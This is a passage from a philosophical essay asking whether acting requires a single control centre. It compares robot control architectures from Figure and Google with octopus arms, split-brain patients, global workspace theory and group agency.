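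Figure describes no such stop command from its planner. The planner changes its code, and the movement network has learned to respond to the change. In the 2025 version, the movement network also estimated the percentage of the task completed, which let it predict when its behaviour should end. Google gives the equivalent job to the orchestrator. Figure trained its balance network to follow movements while staying upright, so that network could presumably hold back a reach that would tip the robot over. If so, the lowest part can overrule the parts above it to prevent a fall.

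Removing a part gives the least expected results. Google's robot still made progress of up to 44% without its orchestrator. The orchestrator can't move anything without an action model, because its only output is text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*. If the planner in the 2025 Helix had frozen, the movement network would probably have kept reading the last code in memory and pursuing an old goal. A Helix 02 robot without its balance network would have joint targets but no motor commands, and would fall. This doesn't mean the balance network is in charge, since removing the battery would also make the robot fall.

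By most of these criteria, the orchestrator is in charge of Google's system. It sets most of the intermediate goals, can stop the action model, and combines the widest range of information, though the robot can do some things without it. In Figure's Helix 02, the planner sets goals and the movement network combines sensor readings, but no part clearly has the power to stop the others. Google's robot therefore has something close to a control centre in the functional sense, while Figure's divides that function among its networks. On the sufficiency inference, Google's robot would have a better claim to states that are about things, even if both robots fetched the same cup equally well.

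Even in Google's system, being in charge of a task is different from performing it. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with three kinds of executor: an action model on a real robot, an action model in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. The orchestrator chooses the goal and judges whether the step is complete, whether the executor is an action model or a person. But when the person picks up an object, most people would say that the operator picked it up, so choosing the goal and judging completion can't be what makes a grasp the orchestrator's own action.

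### One network in two robots, one planner for several

So far, each controller has had one body. In 2025, Figure showed two robots putting away groceries together, and New Atlas' *Figure's humanoids start doing tasks they weren't trained for* described them as running "a single Helix instance". By Figure's own account, however, the robots had identical network weights, but each ran its own copy on its own processors. Each also had its own instruction, with one told to hand over a bag of cookies and the other to receive it and put it in a drawer.

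If these robots are agents at all, they are two agents, because switching one off would have left the other with its entire controller. Their shared weights made them alike but did not pool their information or settle conflicts between them.

The same is true of the pair in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, from May 2026, which tidied a room, including making the bed, in under two minutes. Figure says that there was "no shared planner between them, no message passing, no central coordinator". Each robot watched the other through its own cameras. According to Figure, each inferred its partner's intent from motion, but the demonstration shows only that they adjusted to each other's movements. Some of the coordination happened through the duvet. When one robot pulled, the fabric moved on the other side of the bed and changed what its partner saw, much as Herbert's wheels signalled to its arm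 by stopping.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 may be a different case. Google DeepMind says that the model can coordinate several robots in the same space, but also that the robots can communicate and "autonomously delegate tasks". Hansen and Xu give the example of a humanoid working with a two-armed Franka robot. These descriptions fit either a single running planner that receives images from both robots and sends each its steps, or a separate copy of the planner for each robot, with the copies exchanging messages. If the link between the robots were cut, separate copies would leave each robot with a planner, while a single shared planner would lose contact with at least one robot.

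A shared planner can be outside both robots. According to UA.News, Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer version of Google's system, runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses to commands. Google reports that humanoids using it assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate, so a robot can do useful work with part of its controller in another building.

Suppose one planner runs two robots, combining the images from both cameras and choosing which robot will take the cup. If a control centre is defined by its function, this looks like one agent with two bodies, at least as far as the task is concerned. But if the cup slips in the humanoid's hand, only the humanoid's own action model can respond at once, and nothing in the other robot changes until the planner reacts.

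Korsgaard's argument from having only one body is also weaker here. Two robots in different corners of a room can both act even if their goals are incompatible, but they have to agree on what to do when they pick up the same duvet. The need for unity therefore depends partly on what the bodies are doing, and it may end when the shared task does.

Whether groups of people can be agents is an old question, and robots complicate it. An engineer could presumably switch two robots from one shared planner to two separate copies of it without changing their bodies or network weights. If agency belongs to whatever pools the information and settles the conflicts, this change in a software setting raises the number of agents from one to two. Someone who finds that absurd could count agents by bodies instead, but would then have to explain why the shared planner's decisions should belong to two agents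 rather than one.

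## Does acting require that one thing in the agent be in charge?

A person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but nobody would say that the person did it. In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this example to divide the problem of action into two parts. The first is to explain what it is for something to guide a movement. The second is to explain when the guidance belongs to the agent and when it belongs only to a mechanism in the agent's body, as with the pupils. Something in the cup robot guided its fingers when the cup slipped, and the second part of the problem is whether that guidance belonged to the robot or only to a mechanism inside it.

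Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that an agent guides a movement only if something central in it, such as an executive system or a deliberating self, controls the movement or could do so. If they are right, we could tell from a robot's architecture whether it acted.

### What pupils and fingers have in common

Frankfurt was arguing against the theory that an action is a movement with the right mental causes. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, calls this theory the current orthodoxy and reconstructs Frankfurt's objection to it. The causes may be over by the time the movement happens, so the theory doesn't require the agent to be in touch with the movement as it happens. The theory therefore counts a movement as an action even when the right cause produces it in the wrong way. Suppose the planner orders the robot to put the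 cup down, and a software fault makes that order cut the power to the hand. The fingers go slack and the cup drops onto the counter. The order caused the cup to land there, but the robot didn't put it down.

Frankfurt looked at the movement itself. For him, something guides a movement if it would correct the movement when other forces pushed it off course, even if it isn't correcting anything at the moment. A driver coasting downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, is still guiding the car because she is ready to brake or steer.

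The slip response fits this definition, since a tighter grip makes up for the slip. The balance network's corrections fit it too, but so do the pupils' adjustments, so the definition solves only half of the problem. Frankfurt couldn't solve the other half by limiting agency to creatures that think about what they are doing, because he recognised many levels of agency, from a spider spinning a web to a person casting a vote. Looking for complicated movements doesn't help either, since some neurological patients have a hand that carries out complex actions they disown.

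Aguilar connects Frankfurt's problem with what philosophers call the absent agent. A theory that explains an action entirely through processes inside the agent seems to leave the agent with nothing to do. The cup robot's fingertip sensors and its two lower networks explain everything its fingers did. Giving the robot itself a role in the explanation requires some further fact, and its having a control centre is an obvious candidate.

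### A centre in a single cell

According to the philosopher Tyler Burge, an organism acts when its behaviour comes from its central behavioural capacities. He calls this primitive agency and extends it to single-celled organisms, which have no beliefs or intentions.

If Burge is right, a swimming cell has a centre, in whatever sense acting requires one, but has no states that are about something. This would undermine the sufficiency inference. Some philosophers credit single cells with very simple states of that kind, so the example won't persuade everyone. But on Burge's view, something can act without having intentionality, so proving that every agent has a centre would not prove that everything with a centre has intentionality.

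In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) asks what could be central in a cell under Burge's account, and considers the nucleus and then the central nervous system. Neither looks promising, since a human body has trillions of nuclei, none of which directs the whole, and a single cell has no nervous system. If we say instead that any coordinated movement of the whole organism issues from its central capacities, no observation could count against the theory. Pollon concludes that nobody can refute Burge's account empirically and that it is therefore trivial.

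That verdict may be too harsh, because a definition can be useful for sorting cases even if no experiment could refute it. But if a centre is defined by coordinated behaviour, the definition doesn't help with the cup robot, because we would have to decide whether the robot acted before we could say whether it had a centre.

Pollon's own proposal is that simple organisms move towards the best overall place for them, given several features of their surroundings that often conflict. A single-celled alga, for example, needs light but swims away from light that is too strong. This makes settling conflicts a mark of agency without naming a centre that settles them. On this view, the robot's walk around the furniture would probably count as something like agency, but the proposal gives little basis for judging the grip, because the grip didn't take the robot anywhere.

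### An executive system

In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler makes a more precise claim about a narrower group of animals. He begins with a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. The monkey guides its attention from one spot to the next until a bright object appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention. Attention shifts in both cases, but only the search is something the monkey does.

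Buehler thinks the difference lies in the central executive, which psychologists describe as a system that coordinates the others. Its main functions are switching between tasks, keeping relevant information active in memory, and suppressing distractions and habitual responses. He doesn't tie it to a particular part of the brain.

In the macaque's search, the executive does little. It activates a picture-like memory of a berry. The visual system compares this template with what is in view and gives each location a priority. Attention moves to the location with the highest priority, then to the next if there is no berry there. When the template matches, the executive can switch the monkey from searching to reaching.

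Much of the evidence comes from giving people something else to do while they search. Lavie and colleagues found that people who also had to generate random numbers or do calculations shifted their attention to distractors more often. Oh and Kim slowed people's searches by making them memorise the locations of four squares. Olivers and Eimer had participants memorise a colour for a later test and search for something else, and the memorised colour attracted their attention during the search. This effect doubled when participants couldn't predict whether the search or the memory test would come first and so had to keep both goals ready. Buehler takes this to show that a memory guides the search when the executive gives it resources and merely interferes otherwise.

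These experiments show that guided search and executive control occur together, but not that guidance consists in executive control. Buehler suggests that executive control partly constitutes guidance in primates, and conjectures that some "central structure" plays the same role in every agent. A central structure is any structure that integrates and coordinates an individual's subsystems. In a ciliate, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, it might be the membrane.

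The cup robot's planner resembles an executive because it keeps track of the task and moves on to the next step. It never received the touch readings, but this doesn't make the grip a mere reflex. The macaque's executive supplies a goal, and other processes calculate each shift of attention. The planner's code for "carry the cup" may serve as a goal in the same way, since the movement network receives it along with the touch readings.

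An engineer could find out by producing the same slip while the planner's code called for letting go of the cup. If the fingers let the cup slide, the goal was governing the response. If they clamped shut anyway, the slip triggered the grip regardless of the goal, much as the bright object captured the monkey's attention. This test is unnecessary under Buehler's broader notion of a central structure, because the movement network coordinates the whole body and therefore qualifies. The grip then looks like the robot's own action whatever the planner was doing.

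Two commentators on Buehler's paper doubt that the executive explains guidance. One of them, Peter Fazekas, argues that even in a deliberate search, attention always goes to the location with the highest priority, and the goal only makes it more likely that the target is there. He compares the executive to a mountain guide who leads her party up one summit after another, checking at the top of each whether it is the right one. Buehler replies that this guide has only a drawing of the peak and is working in fog, so her success rate is impressive.

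Mark Fortney's objection is more serious. Alan Baddeley, who introduced the central executive with Graham Hitch in 1974, called it "virtually a homunculus", a little man in the head who does the clever things the other parts can't. He thought it was a useful label for what psychologists still had to explain, and hoped they would eventually do without it. If the executive is only a label, it can hardly explain guidance. Buehler answers that psychologists have since made progress by breaking it down into switching, maintenance and inhibition, which they can define and measure more precisely. This is a good reply to the charge that the executive explains nothing, but it also makes the executive less like one thing in charge. If experiments can separate the three functions, they might belong to a single system or to separate systems that usually work together.

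### Being able to step in

A third commentator asks about routine actions, such as walking to the kitchen in the morning or playing a well-rehearsed piece of music. Psychologists normally think the executive is needed for actions that have not become routine. If guidance requires the executive to be active, people don't guide much of what they ordinarily do. If it only requires that people could step in, like Frankfurt's coasting driver, it isn't clear why the executive has to be involved.

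Ismael accepts that being able to step in is enough for a routine to count as ours. In *On Being Someone*, she argues that practised routines belong to us because they are available to the standpoint from which we deliberate and we can bring them under its control. She compares them with covert CIA operations, which count as things the government does even if the legislature never approved them. Her view also separates breathing from the widening of the pupils. People can hold their breath if they decide to, so breathing can be something they do, but they can widen their pupils only indirectly, for instance by walking into a dark room.

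In Canada, Kenneth Parks got up, drove to his in-laws' house, took a knife from the kitchen and stabbed his mother-in-law to death, all while he was asleep. A court acquitted him because his actions were unconscious and involuntary, and an appeal court upheld the acquittal. Bello and Bridewell (2017), in *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, point out that he still seems to have been an intelligent agent, since he could drive and search for a knife. He must have corrected the car's course many times on the way. But he couldn't consider his actions and veto them, and that ability may be what an agent lacks when nothing in it can intervene.

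Bello and Bridewell explain the difference by distinguishing three grades of control:

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control0 | Fixed or learned responses to situations | A thermostat |
| Control1 | Working out what might happen and choosing in the light of it | A thirsty deer that smells a bear |
| Control2 | Weighing explicit norms, and staying committed despite distractions | A hungry man who could steal a sandwich |

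The upper two grades both require attention. An agent has to turn its attention away from its routine responses to compare alternatives, and it has to control what it attends to in order to keep a commitment, as someone on a diet does by staying away from a café that sells doughnuts. The hungry man needs attention to work out whether a rule against stealing applies to this sandwich, and whether offering to pay later would make taking it acceptable.

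The paper's title is broader than its conclusion, which is only that there is no *human-level* agency without control of attention. That leaves room for lesser grades of agency, and the cup robot's slip response belongs to one of them. The response is learned, and Bello and Bridewell think systems at this grade count as agents only because they act. The planner might reach control1 if it compared several ways of carrying the cup before choosing one. To reach control2, the robot would have to treat a rule such as "don't spill anything on the carpet" as something it ought to follow and could break. A spill-avoidance routine that fixed its movements wouldn't be enough.

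Attention doesn't solve the problem of the absent agent, however. Bello and Bridewell admit that they have "presumed that something was doing the controlling". They describe what an agent can do with attention, but they don't explain what makes that attention the agent's own.

The planner's ability to step in is also limited. It works too slowly to have prevented the first squeeze, though it could have ended the grip a moment later. A government can call off a covert operation only if somebody tells it about the plan, and the planner receives no signals from the fingertips. Unless the planner happens to see the cup slipping, it can stop the grip only in a weak sense.

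### Dennett and Ismael on the missing self

The idea of stepping in assumes that there is someone to do it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we imagine this someone sitting in a "Cartesian theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. There is no such place in the brain, where many processes run in parallel and no single one is served by all the others. Dennett compares looking for the self to his first visit to London, when he followed a sign for the "Subway" in search of trains and kept coming out on the other side of the road. In the same way, he says, you can go in through the eye, search the whole brain and come out along a motor nerve without meeting anybody.

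Dennett treats the self as a useful fiction. He compares it to a centre of gravity, a point that helps a physicist predict whether a chair will tip over, even though no special particle has to be there. A person's self is the centre of the story that she and others tell about her. The story helps people understand and predict her, but it would be a mistake to look for a part of her brain that is the self.

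Ismael agrees that there is no self to find in the head, but she denies that this makes the self unreal, because we shouldn't expect to find it there. We wouldn't expect to find a corporation inside its headquarters as something separate from its members either. A corporation exists because its members are organised in a certain way, so she asks what sort of organisation could produce a self.

Acting requires more than organisation. The parts of a steam engine constrain one another so tightly that a student can follow about a dozen quantities instead of tracking every particle, but nothing in the engine decides for the whole. The same is true of self-organising systems such as termite colonies and road traffic. A self-governing system pools what its parts know, and also weighs their competing demands and judges what would be best for the whole. The difference is like the one between an army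 under central command and bands of rebels who each fight their own war. Ismael thinks of this government as the machinery through which the parts reach and carry out a common decision, rather than as a separate ruler. In people, it works alongside a great deal of self-organisation, such as the heartbeat and much of balance.

According to *On Being Someone*, self-government gives a system three kinds of unity that an engine or an ant colony lacks.

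**Synthetic unity** comes from fitting information from different sources into one frame of reference. Detectives do this when they work out that the bang one witness heard and the flash another saw were the same event, or that the glove one person lost is the glove someone else found. The resulting story contains things that no single witness saw, and it exposes errors because the accounts have to fit together. Merely collecting the statements would not have the same effect. The brain does something similar when it identifies the thing a person feels with the thing she sees.

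**Univocity** means speaking with one voice. Twelve jurors may disagree, but the jury has no opinion until it announces a verdict. Announcing the verdict makes it the jury's decision, whatever each juror thinks privately. A body that speaks with one voice also takes on obligations. We can criticise the Supreme Court if its rulings conflict, even though its justices may contradict one another without fault. Similarly, a person who says "I think that p" commits herself to what follows from p and can check her other beliefs against it.

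**Dynamical unity** exists when this voice directs the parts. For example, voters pass laws that limit what each of them may do, or a committee agrees on a plan and disbands, and each member carries out a share of it. Without dynamical unity, an agent could make excellent judgements and still act on its strongest appetite, like a country with an ineffective government.

Dennett and Ismael may disagree less than they seem to. Ismael says that even Dennett, in the details of his theory, accepts that people form a deliberative standpoint that can influence what they do. Both also reject the idea of an inner place where everything comes together. They disagree about whether forming the standpoint creates a real subject or only a convenient fictional character.

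The comparison with a centre of gravity seems to favour Ismael, because the legs of a chair don't respond to its centre of gravity as such, whereas court officers do respond to a verdict. But Dennett could reply that stories have effects too. People often act in ways that fit their idea of who they are, and the hero of the story is still not an extra thing in the world. The disagreement then depends on how often people decide before they act and how often they make up the decision afterwards. Ismael allows that the second may happen more than we used to think, and we could learn how much more only from evidence about brains and behaviour.

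I find her examples less helpful on another point.

Detectives, jurors and voters are already agents who understand what they hear, so the examples show how one agent might arise from many. In a brain or a robot, one agent has to arise from parts that aren't agents. Ismael attributes the merging of the senses to processes below the level of the person, so that step doesn't require anything like detectives inside the agent, but it is harder to see what would do what the jurors do.

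### Which unities does the cup robot have?

The cup robot has some synthetic unity because its movement network combines sight with touch. This sets it apart from Herbert, the can-collecting robot. Ismael thinks that many simpler animals are like Herbert in having separate loops of sensing and movement that work well together but have no shared point of view.

But a network can receive several signals without fitting them into one frame. This one could have learned which joint targets go with which mixtures of readings without ever treating the cup it sees as the cup it feels. A better test would be to let the robot handle a cup in the dark and then see whether it could pick out the same cup by sight. Even if it passed, its synthetic unity would be incomplete, because the owner's words reach only the planner and the touch readings reach only the movement network.

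The robot has no voice in Ismael's sense. Its planner sends out numerical codes, which instruct another network and don't ascribe beliefs to the robot. Adding a loudspeaker wouldn't change much. If the planner announced "I think the cup is safe" while the fingers were struggling to hold it, the announcement wouldn't reflect what the fingers had detected. For it to be the robot's own judgement, the robot would have to draw on information from its parts, notice the contradiction and treat it as something to put right. Google's action model comes a little closer, since its written notes influence its next movements, but a note about what to pick up next does not yet commit the model to a consistent set of beliefs.

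Dynamical unity depends on the voice, so strictly speaking the robot lacks dynamical unity too. It does have a chain of command from the planner down to the motors. Ismael would also expect the decisions to take account of what is good for the whole system, but Figure describes nothing that weighs the owner's request against, say, the risk of damaging the robot's hand. The cup robot is therefore more centralised than a termite colony but falls well short of self-government, and on Ismael's account there is nobody yet for the grip to belong to.

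### Catching circles

All of these proposals look inside the agent. In *Beyond persons*, de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007) warn that this can lead researchers to confuse the agent's perspective with a component of its architecture. They borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees all the buildings and then asks where the university is. Someone who has traced every signal in the cup robot and then asks which one is the robot's own view of the cup may be making the same mistake.

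Their main case is an agent that Randall Beer evolved in a computer simulation. It moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Seven distance sensors, spread over 30 degrees, feed five artificial neurons, which drive two motor neurons, one for each direction. Beer let the most successful agents pass on their network settings over many generations, and the best one made the right choice more than 97% of the time.

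When Beer analysed how the agent worked, he found no neuron or group of neurons that served as a circle detector. The agent told the shapes apart by moving, which continually changed what it sensed and, in turn, how it moved. He concluded that his equations could explain the behaviour without internal representations, and questioned whether theories of cognition need such representations.

de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble accept the analysis but think that Beer throws out too much. Someone who had only the equations would find it extremely hard to see that all this activity served to catch circles. Researchers need the agent-level description to know which features of the surroundings matter and what the mechanism is supposed to explain, so the equations can't replace it. And since no component perceives circles, the description has to be about the whole agent in its environment. "It moved left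 because a circle was falling there" is true of the agent and of none of its neurons.

All seven of the agent's sensors feed the same five neurons, which determine whether it goes left or right. Those neurons are a small control centre in the functional sense, so the case doesn't show that an agent can do without one. It does show that a part can pool information and direct the whole agent without containing the agent's view of the world. This matters for the sufficiency inference because finding the robot's control centre would not be the same as finding a part whose states are about cups.

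A defender of the central executive can accept all this. Buehler says that a monkey guides its search through an executive system, but the monkey is still the one searching, just as it is the monkey that sees when it sees with its eyes. Ismael can give a similar answer, since her agent is a point of view, or perhaps the whole body that the point of view unifies, and neither is a component.

The defender can also point out that agent-level explanation doesn't solve Frankfurt's problem. Saying that an animal's pupils widened to let in more light explains the movement by its use to the whole animal, as "to catch the circle" does for Beer's agent, but widening the pupils still isn't something the animal does. An executive system at least offers a way to tell actions from movements like this one. Counting backwards, for instance, should interfere more with a search for berries than with the pupils'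 response to light.

It is hard to decide how much a structure must do to count as a centre. The third commentator on Buehler's paper suggests that the coordination of an individual's abilities may explain guidance without a central structure that does the coordinating. Buehler could reply that he counts anything that integrates and coordinates as a central structure, but Pollon's complaint about Burge would then apply to him too. In a ciliate, an electrical change in the membrane can make hairs all over the cell reverse together. If that makes the membrane a centre, Herbert's wheels might be one too, since their stopping set off the arm. A stricter definition that required switching, maintenance and inhibition would exclude Herbert, but it might also exclude the spider spinning its web, because nobody yet knows whether spiders have those functions.

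## Do animals, people and groups act from a single centre?

If something that everyone accepts as an agent has no single centre, then lacking one is not reason enough alone to deny that a robot is an agent. This argument needs an example that is clearly an agent and lacks a centre in the same sense as the robot. The usual candidates are octopuses, people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, healthy human brains, and committees.

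### An arm without an octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) reports that 60% to 70% of them are in the arms and only 45 to 50 million are in the central brain. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes that process vision. That is very few for so many cells, so the arms probably do much of their processing locally.

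When an octopus reaches for something, a bend travels along the arm towards the tip. Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between arm and brain and then stimulated the arm mechanically or electrically. The arms still extended almost exactly as normal. Their paper, *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, concluded that the arm's own circuits contain the basic program for the movement. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* estimates that the brain has to control only three or four variables to produce a reach, such as the direction of the arm's base.

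The severed arm extended, but it wasn't reaching for anything. The experimenter had triggered the movement, which the brain normally does. According to Carls-Diamante, the brain selects, starts and stops an action, while the arm works out the details. The brain may also restrain the arms. In older experiments, the suckers of a severed arm kept gripping whatever touched them for up to three hours, and gripped harder than they normally do on an intact animal.

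It was less clear whether the brain could direct a single arm. When researchers electrically stimulated the highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement, never one specific arm alone. The zoologist Martin Wells had argued that an octopus would need exceptional machinery to work out the position of a single arm, and that there was no evidence of any. Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, tested this with a maze in which an octopus had to use one arm to reach the visually marked compartment out of three. The animals learned to do it, so they must have combined what they saw with information about where the arm was.

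In a second set of experiments, the octopuses couldn't use sight. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account from OIST, the Japanese institute where one of the researchers had worked, describes an opaque Y-shaped tube with food that the animal could reach on only one side. Five out of six octopuses learned which way to push the arm. Another six had to choose between a rough branch and a smooth one, and again five succeeded. Once an octopus had learned, it could solve the maze with arms it had never used there, so the arms can't have been learning separately. The researcher Tamar Gutnick describes the octopus as having one brain, though she also calls its arms "very clever".

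*Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* contrasts the octopus with "sense, plan, act" designs like Shakey's, which would require the brain to specify each movement precisely. The octopus's brain instead seems to send out general programs, which the arms adapt to what they touch. The cup robot divides the work in much the same way. Although the octopus is often used as an example of decentralised control, it is more centralised than the robot in one respect. Touch from a single arm can change what the octopus's brain selects, whereas the robot's planner never receives the fingertip readings.

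Carls-Diamante also speculates that each arm may have its own field of consciousness, but notes growing evidence that the animal's experience is unified. Even if the arms do feel something, the maze results suggest that no single arm makes the animal's learned choices.

### Two hemispheres in one patient

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left half usually produces speech.

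Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found that "split-brain" patients often said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on their left, even though their left hand could pick out the correct object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews these results. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain the drawing. In another experiment, a digit appeared on his left and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. This looks like two agents playing a game, though perhaps Joe knew the digit all along and the game helped him find the word.

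Outside the laboratory, the same patients behave in a socially ordinary way and report feeling unchanged. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, found signs of unity in the laboratory too. They tested two patients whose scans had confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare stimuli on opposite sides of the visual field, but both were aware of stimuli on either side and could report where they were, with either hand or in words. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at matching pictures to words on the right, but it made no difference whether he answered by hand or aloud. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the cut had divided perception but not consciousness.

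Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) explain the results by "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere makes a slight movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other notices it. Such a cue could convey where a light had flashed. If this is right, there may be two agents that have learned to cooperate, like Figure's bedroom robots, which exchanged no messages but watched each other move. As Discover pointed out, both of Pinto's patients had their operations decades earlier, so they had plenty of time to learn. Other researchers attribute the results to the deeper connections that the surgery leaves intact, or to the partial control that each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side.

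Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested a new group of patients. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other:

| Patient | Extent of the cut | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
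| NR | Complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left intact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ said she felt nothing when the experimenter placed an object in her left hand, yet she could locate touches on that hand with her left thumb. Bekir and colleagues saw no sign of the unified responding that Pinto's group had reported.

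Their results don't settle the dispute. They ran few trials, and they tested their three fully split patients between six months and three years after surgery, so time since surgery may explain the difference from Pinto's patients. NR also named three of five objects in his left hand, a score that only just falls within what the study counts as chance.

BT may be the most instructive patient. His operation left a small part of the corpus callosum intact at the back, where, according to textbook anatomy, only visual information should cross, yet he showed no disconnection on any test. Six years after the operation, this narrow link was apparently enough for his hemispheres to work as one.

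Philosophers disagree about how many agents a fully split brain contains. Pinto's group favours one agent whose experience is poorly integrated. Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher and co-author of the 2020 review, argues that there are two thinkers, each with its own experiences and intentions, but only one person. Neither thinker regards itself as one of a pair, and each uses "I" for the whole human being. The review also cites her work for the possibility that two agents share some of their experiences and decisions.

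de Haan and colleagues propose a way to test this. A patient would choose freely between four options by imagining something different for each, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, it would be difficult to maintain that one agent had made them.

Even that result would do little to show that a robot without a centre can be an agent. If there are two agents, each hemisphere still combines what it sees and feels and directs a hand, so each agent may have its own centre. The patients would show that one body can act without a single centre, which leaves open whether one agent can.

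### A workspace in the healthy brain

Global workspace theory is an influential account of how the many processes in a healthy brain work together. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed a neuronal version. According to the theory, specialised processes work mostly unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the information that gets in, which makes it conscious and available for speech, memory and movement.

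If you smell burning while reading, the process that detects the smell controls neither your speech nor your legs. Once the smell reaches the workspace, though, you can name it, remember the toast and get up. The workspace broadcasts information back to the same processes that compete to supply it, so it has no inner audience of the kind that Dennett mocks. It functions as a centre because it pools information and limits what the whole system attends to at one time, but it has less control than a planner because it doesn't issue orders.

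In the theory's neural version, this happens mainly in the frontal regions, a claim that experiments can test. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared this version with a rival theory in which consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. The 256 participants looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity by one of three methods.

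*Beyond Cortical Signatures* explains that each theory failed an important prediction. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, because the content of consciousness had changed. The researchers didn't find one, although the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony between regions at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find either. The consortium declared no winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories again in monkeys and mice.

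The missing burst counts more clearly against a location for the workspace than against the workspace itself. A defender could place the workspace elsewhere in the brain, but doing so after every failed prediction would make the theory hard to refute. The experiment also studied how people perceive pictures, so it left open whether broadcasting coordinates their actions.

Split-brain patients may provide another test of the two theories. De Haan and colleagues take both to imply that a fully split brain has two conscious subjects, since each hemisphere has its own frontal hub and far more connections within itself than to the other. If Pinto's group is right that there is only one subject, that would be evidence against both theories.

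The cup robot has nothing like a global workspace, because there was never a stage when every part of it could use both the owner's request and the information about the slip.

### Three voters and one committee

A committee has no brain of its own, but people still hold it to its decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to explain how a group can have attitudes that differ from its members'.

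Suppose three people are deciding whether to buy a household robot. They will buy it only if it is safe (p) and affordable (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. Ben rejects "p and q" because he rejects q, and Cleo rejects it because she rejects p. But the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q", which is a contradiction. If the committee adopts the majority view on every question, any decision about whether to buy the robot will contradict something else it has decided.

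Another voting rule of the same kind wouldn't help. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgements on such a set of propositions if it accepts any consistent votes, gives every voter the same weight, and applies the same rule to each proposition, using only the votes on that proposition.

Groups usually escape the dilemma by giving up the last condition. The committee could vote on p and q and then draw the conclusion, in which case it buys the robot although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could take the propositions in order and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If it begins with "p and q", it rejects that. If it then accepts p, it has to reject q, although a majority accepts q. The same votes can therefore lead to different group attitudes under different procedures. List and Pettit also describe a procedure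 in which members vote provisionally, then look for contradictions and decide together which judgement to change.

The members' votes and the procedure together determine what the committee thinks. But nobody can work out the committee's view on "p and q" by counting the members' views on "p and q". List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A company can meet these conditions if its procedures keep its judgements reasonably consistent and its staff act on those judgements.

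In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares companies with some AI systems, since both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to the social world. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporate entities, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. If List is right, having three networks doesn't rule out the cup robot being a single agent, just as having three members doesn't rule out the committee being one.

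The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because Ana, Ben and Cleo understand what "safe" means, and the committee's judgement seems to get its meaning from them. Three circuits that understand nothing could produce the same table by each outputting yes or no for p, q and "p and q", and a few lines of code could resolve the contradiction in the same way. So even if a procedure unifies a system's outputs, they may not be about anything.

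### A thousand robots and no committee

A Kilobot is a robot slightly wider than a large coin. It moves on vibrating legs and exchanges infrared messages with neighbours up to ten centimetres away. It can measure a neighbour's distance but not its direction. In 2014, roboticists published an experiment in which 1,024 Kilobots arranged themselves into shapes chosen in advance.

Every robot had the same program and the same picture of the target shape. The process worked as follows:

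1. A person placed four "seed" robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should begin.
2. The seeds broadcast the number zero. Every other robot took a number one higher than the lowest it received, which told it roughly how many steps it was from the seeds.
3. Robots at the edge of the crowd set off at random intervals and followed the edge round to the seeds.
4. Once a robot could measure its distance from at least three robots that already had positions, it calculated its own coordinates.
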